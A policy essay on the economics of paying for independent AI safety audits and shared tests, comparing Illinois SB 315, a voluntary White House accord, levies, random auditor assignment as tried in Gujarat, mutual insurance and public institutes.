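A government can make developers pay for outside scrutiny whether or not their rivals do. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

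The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an accounting firm.

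Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York require these companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

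| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must hire an auditor** | The six signatories | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| **When** | By 31 December 2026 | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later |
| **What the auditor does** | Monitors model safety | Checks compliance with the Act and assesses internal controls |
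| **Penalty for refusing** | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor mainly checks a developer against its own promises. The developer writes a framework explaining how it judges and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. The auditor does not have to test models for dangerous abilities. If a framework relies on a weak test, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer ran it as promised.

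The penalties are also modest. If a full audit cost $2 million, a developer that cared only about money would rather risk a first fine of $1 million. Most developers probably care more about the lawsuit and the bad publicity than about the fine.

### Why audit fees do not pay for common tests

Suppose six developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit, for a total of $12 million. The auditors would spend most of it on people who read documents and interview staff. An auditor that also built a $3 million test suite would tend to lose clients to a cheaper rival, because developers choose their own auditors and an audit without the suite would satisfy the law equally well. A certifier that pays for new test items can lose clients in the same way.

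If customers did insist on good tests, the auditors would duplicate one another's work. Three auditors with two clients each might spend $9 million on three similar suites, or $1.5 million per developer. One shared suite would cost each developer $500,000. Auditors also have the same reason as developers to let someone else write the test items.

Lawmakers could connect the two by naming tests that every audit must include. If each of the six audits included a $500,000 fee to the owner of the common suite, the owner would collect $3 million a year. Someone in government would have to choose the tests and replace them as they stopped being useful, and the suite's owner would have a strong financial incentive to lobby against replacing it.

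Because auditors are scarce, much of the new money may go to higher fees rather than more work. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors lack the safety expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience. Compulsory audits could even make shared tests more expensive for a few years, because the same experts write the test items.

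Other states or Congress may copy the Illinois rule. DLA Piper (2026) reports that independent audits are being considered in connection with a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard that it judges at least equivalent, so one federal audit could replace several state ones. That would reduce paperwork, but the test items would still have no funder.

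### A levy

A levy makes every covered developer pay into a common fund, whether or not it wants the tests. This prevents free riding on the fund and lets the fund publish whatever is safe to publish. Illinois already has part of such a system. From 2027, large developers must register with a state agency, which will charge them proportionate fees to cover its administration costs. The fees do not cover test suites, but a legislature could extend them to do so.

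If the five developers earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $100 million, about the best total for the group in the example. A developer at the $500 million threshold would pay $500,000. Smaller companies would pay nothing but could still use the tests.

A levy can also fund benefits to the public, which a club of developers has no reason to consider. In the example, raising the total from $99 million to $199 million would leave the five developers about $31 million worse off combined, but the public would gain about $69 million.

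A small levy may not increase total spending on shared work because, as with grants, developers could cut their voluntary payments by the same amount. Joint products would reduce this effect, but a levy reliably increases the total only if it exceeds what developers already spend on shared work.

Total revenue is an awkward base for a levy. The Illinois threshold counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a levy on the same base would apply to Google's search advertising and Amazon's retail sales. Revenue from AI alone would be fairer, but companies that sell AI inside other products could dispute for years how much of the price it accounts for. Training computation is easier to measure and tracks risk somewhat better, though a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computation would pay less.

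The hardest decision is how much to raise. Samuelson's condition defines the efficient amount in theory, but the official who sets the levy would not know what another million dollars of testing is worth. Developers would understate that value to keep the levy down, and evaluators would overstate it because they would receive the money.

### Random auditors and a central pool in Gujarat

A fund could also pay for the audits, which would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

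Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, they changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
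- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover careful work
- technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass.

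Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. Some audit firms worked in both groups and kept passing dirty plants when the plant was paying them, which is hard to explain by incompetence.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A developer-funded pool without repeat measurements might do much less. The repeat measurements also depended on smoke having a concentration that a second team could measure. Two competent teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is because one tried harder to draw out its abilities, so different results would not prove that either team had lied.

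Another difficulty is that there may be few audits and few qualified firms. In a market of six audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean repeating about one, so a pool would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. If only three firms qualified, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting any particular firm and would soon know them all. A random draw would still prevent a developer from dropping a firm for writing a harsh report.

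The factories' response may be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator received the audit reports and could punish a bad polluter severely. In Illinois, the developer publishes its audit report after removing trade secrets and other sensitive material. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, so even an honest report would be less useful if important passages were removed.

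### Independence when the developer still pays

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several developers had just called for outside organisations to work inside AI companies, and the signatories set out five conditions that would make such work credible:

- Evaluators should control what they write. No developer should own or govern them, give them other significant business or make any reward depend on their findings.
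- Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- They should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
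- They should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged staff.

Illinois meets part of the first condition, because a developer may pay its auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. The old system in Gujarat shows why this rule is not enough. An auditor that expects to lose next year's contract over a harsh report has a reason to write a clean one, even without a bonus. The signatories' fourth condition addresses this problem directly, and a central pool is the obvious way to meet it.

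| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | Little routine checking |
| Gujarat, reformed group | A random draw | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Repeat measurements |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | A published report with redactions |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The developer, among independent organisations | Any source that protects against retaliation | Several evaluators, who may disagree in public |

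The letter does not call for evaluators to be assigned at random, so a developer could meet every condition and still invite the three independent organisations whose methods it found least troublesome. Allowing them to publish reduces the harm, since readers can notice a missing test, but evaluators who were never invited would lack the access they need to show what the others missed.

Meeting the conditions would also cost more than an ordinary audit. Hiring three organisations at $2 million each would cost a developer $6 million a year. Many of the signatories lead or work for organisations that do evaluations, including FAR.AI, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they would benefit from a larger market. Their demands still seem justified, because most would make it harder for a developer to influence or suppress an evaluator's findings.

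### Insurance as a forced joint venture

An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would have a reason to fund tests. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that lawmakers could use this incentive to make developers contribute to shared safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but other organisations funded the research.

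The argument starts from the claim that competition leads developers to neglect some safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer that fixes the problem gains sales. But they can't tell whether a developer has lowered a tiny chance of disaster, so that work gives it little advantage over rivals. Exploratory safety research also has large upfront costs, and its results spread to competitors. And because a company can't lose more than it owns, it has less reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

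Trout proposes that the law require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Because the mutual pays the claims whichever member causes the accident, it gains when research makes any member safer, and it loses nothing when one member's research helps another. Requiring developers to join the mutual would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. A *joint underwriting association*, in which several insurance companies share a risk that the normal market avoids, would do the same among insurers.

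Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are each insured for $5 billion and each has a 0.2% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. Expected claims are then $10 million a year per developer, or $50 million in total. If a $20 million testing programme halved the chance of a claim, an insurer covering all five would save $25 million a year, so it would pay for the programme. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $5 million a year, and none would pay for the programme alone.

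Trout attaches several conditions to the proposal:

- The requirement should cover catastrophes that policies usually exclude and leave routine accidents to the ordinary market.
- The insurer should be a specialist with a few large customers and no competitor that could win them by asking for fewer precautions.
- Developers should not be able to use a *pure captive*, an insurer that a single company owns to cover only itself, since it would share nothing with the others.
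- Liability works best if it falls on a known party without anyone having to prove fault.

Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless lawmakers intervene. Insurance can also make developers less careful, because they have less to lose from an accident. The mutual would have to offset that by inspecting its members and charging careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. Insurers would normally base those prices on a record of past catastrophes, but nobody has one.

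The proposal suits evaluations better than some other research. Trout expects it to benefit tests for dangerous abilities and methods for controlling AI agents that nobody can fully trust. An insurer has little reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that is unrelated to its customers' current products.

The size of its cover limits the mutual's incentive to prevent disasters. If a disaster did $50 billion of damage and the mutual owed only $5 billion, the mutual would count only a tenth of the harm when deciding what to spend on prevention. It would also have little reason to study a disaster so large that the mutual could never pay the claims.

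### Public institutes

Governments can avoid these design problems by paying for tests from general taxation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. That is more than twenty times the annual revenue of the Frontier Model Forum. The institute tests new models, often before release, and employs its own researchers.

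The institute's most widely shared product is Inspect, published in 2024. Evaluators, universities and other governments can all build tests in its format, which makes it easier for them to run each other's tests. Maintaining the library with five full-time programmers at $120,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, less than 1% of the institute's budget. The institute also has no model of its own to favour, so it already had the neutrality that Anthropic had to give up Petri to gain.

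The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked on a much smaller scale. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to establish it under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. That is about an eighth of what Britain later spent in a year, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

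Governments also have reason to free ride on each other. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output. If it received 3% of the benefit from a safer model and counted only its own share, it would stop spending when the last pound brought the world £33 of benefit. Britain presumably spends as much as it does because it also wants expertise, early access to models and influence over other countries' rules, which are joint products too.

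### Political change

Governments can withdraw funding for a test suite while it is still useful. According to Mondaq, the American administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI on its first day in office. In June 2026 it set up its own voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models before release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the change but complained, according to Newsday, that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year." The United States and Britain have both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

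A gap of this kind does lasting damage. In the earlier illustration, a suite that loses 40% of its validity each year has 36% left after two years without new items. The experts who wrote the items will have found other jobs, and a new government would have to recruit them again.

The arrangements differ in how easily a new government could end them. A voluntary accord lapses when the White House stops supporting it. An institute depends on each year's budget. A levy written into law continues until the legislature repeals it, although a hostile government could leave the money unspent or appoint opponents of the tests. A mutual insurer with its own reserves might last longest, if the requirement to insure stayed in force.

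### Crowding out

Public spending partly replaces what developers would have paid. If a government spent $50 million on shared tests in the five-developer example, the developers would stop contributing. Total spending would rise from $19 million to $50 million, so taxpayers would get $31 million of extra work for their $50 million. The first few million would add little because they would mostly replace developers' contributions, but money spent after developers had stopped contributing would all go to extra work.

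Private money can also weaken public funding. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* models a society that votes on a tax to fund a public good and on whether to allow private contributions. Allowing contributions can lower the total supply of the good, yet a majority always favours allowing them. Legislators who see developers and foundations paying for tests may likewise conclude that a levy can be smaller. Developers could encourage that belief with a modest voluntary fund, which would cost them much less than a levy of $19.8 million each.

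Public funding displaces less private spending when it goes to tests that developers would not have financed themselves. A free test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons probably replaces little, because customers rarely ask for one. Developers already compete on factual accuracy, so a free test of it may replace a good deal of their own testing. Public funders who want to increase the total amount of testing should therefore give accuracy tests low priority.

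### A taste for dramatic tests

Funders who need to show results will also tend to pay for new test suites and leave old ones uncorrected. A minister or donor can easily explain why a test for pandemic viruses matters, and a frightening result will make the news. An audit that finds faulty answers in two-fifths of last year's test items would get little publicity, although it may do more to improve the accuracy of the next release decision.

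This preference does some good. If Trout is right that competition neglects rare catastrophes, public funding should favour tests for them. The danger is choosing tests for how alarming their results sound. An evaluator that depends on such funding has a reason to design a test that models will fail, or to describe an ambiguous result as a near miss. An evaluator paid by developers has the opposite incentive.

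A fund could guard against both by separating the money for upkeep from the money for new work. If it reserved 30% of a $100 million annual levy, for example, $30 million a year would go to correcting test items, repeating other teams' results and replacing leaked tests, even if the applications for that work looked dull. The people who choose the new tests should not be able to spend the reserved money.
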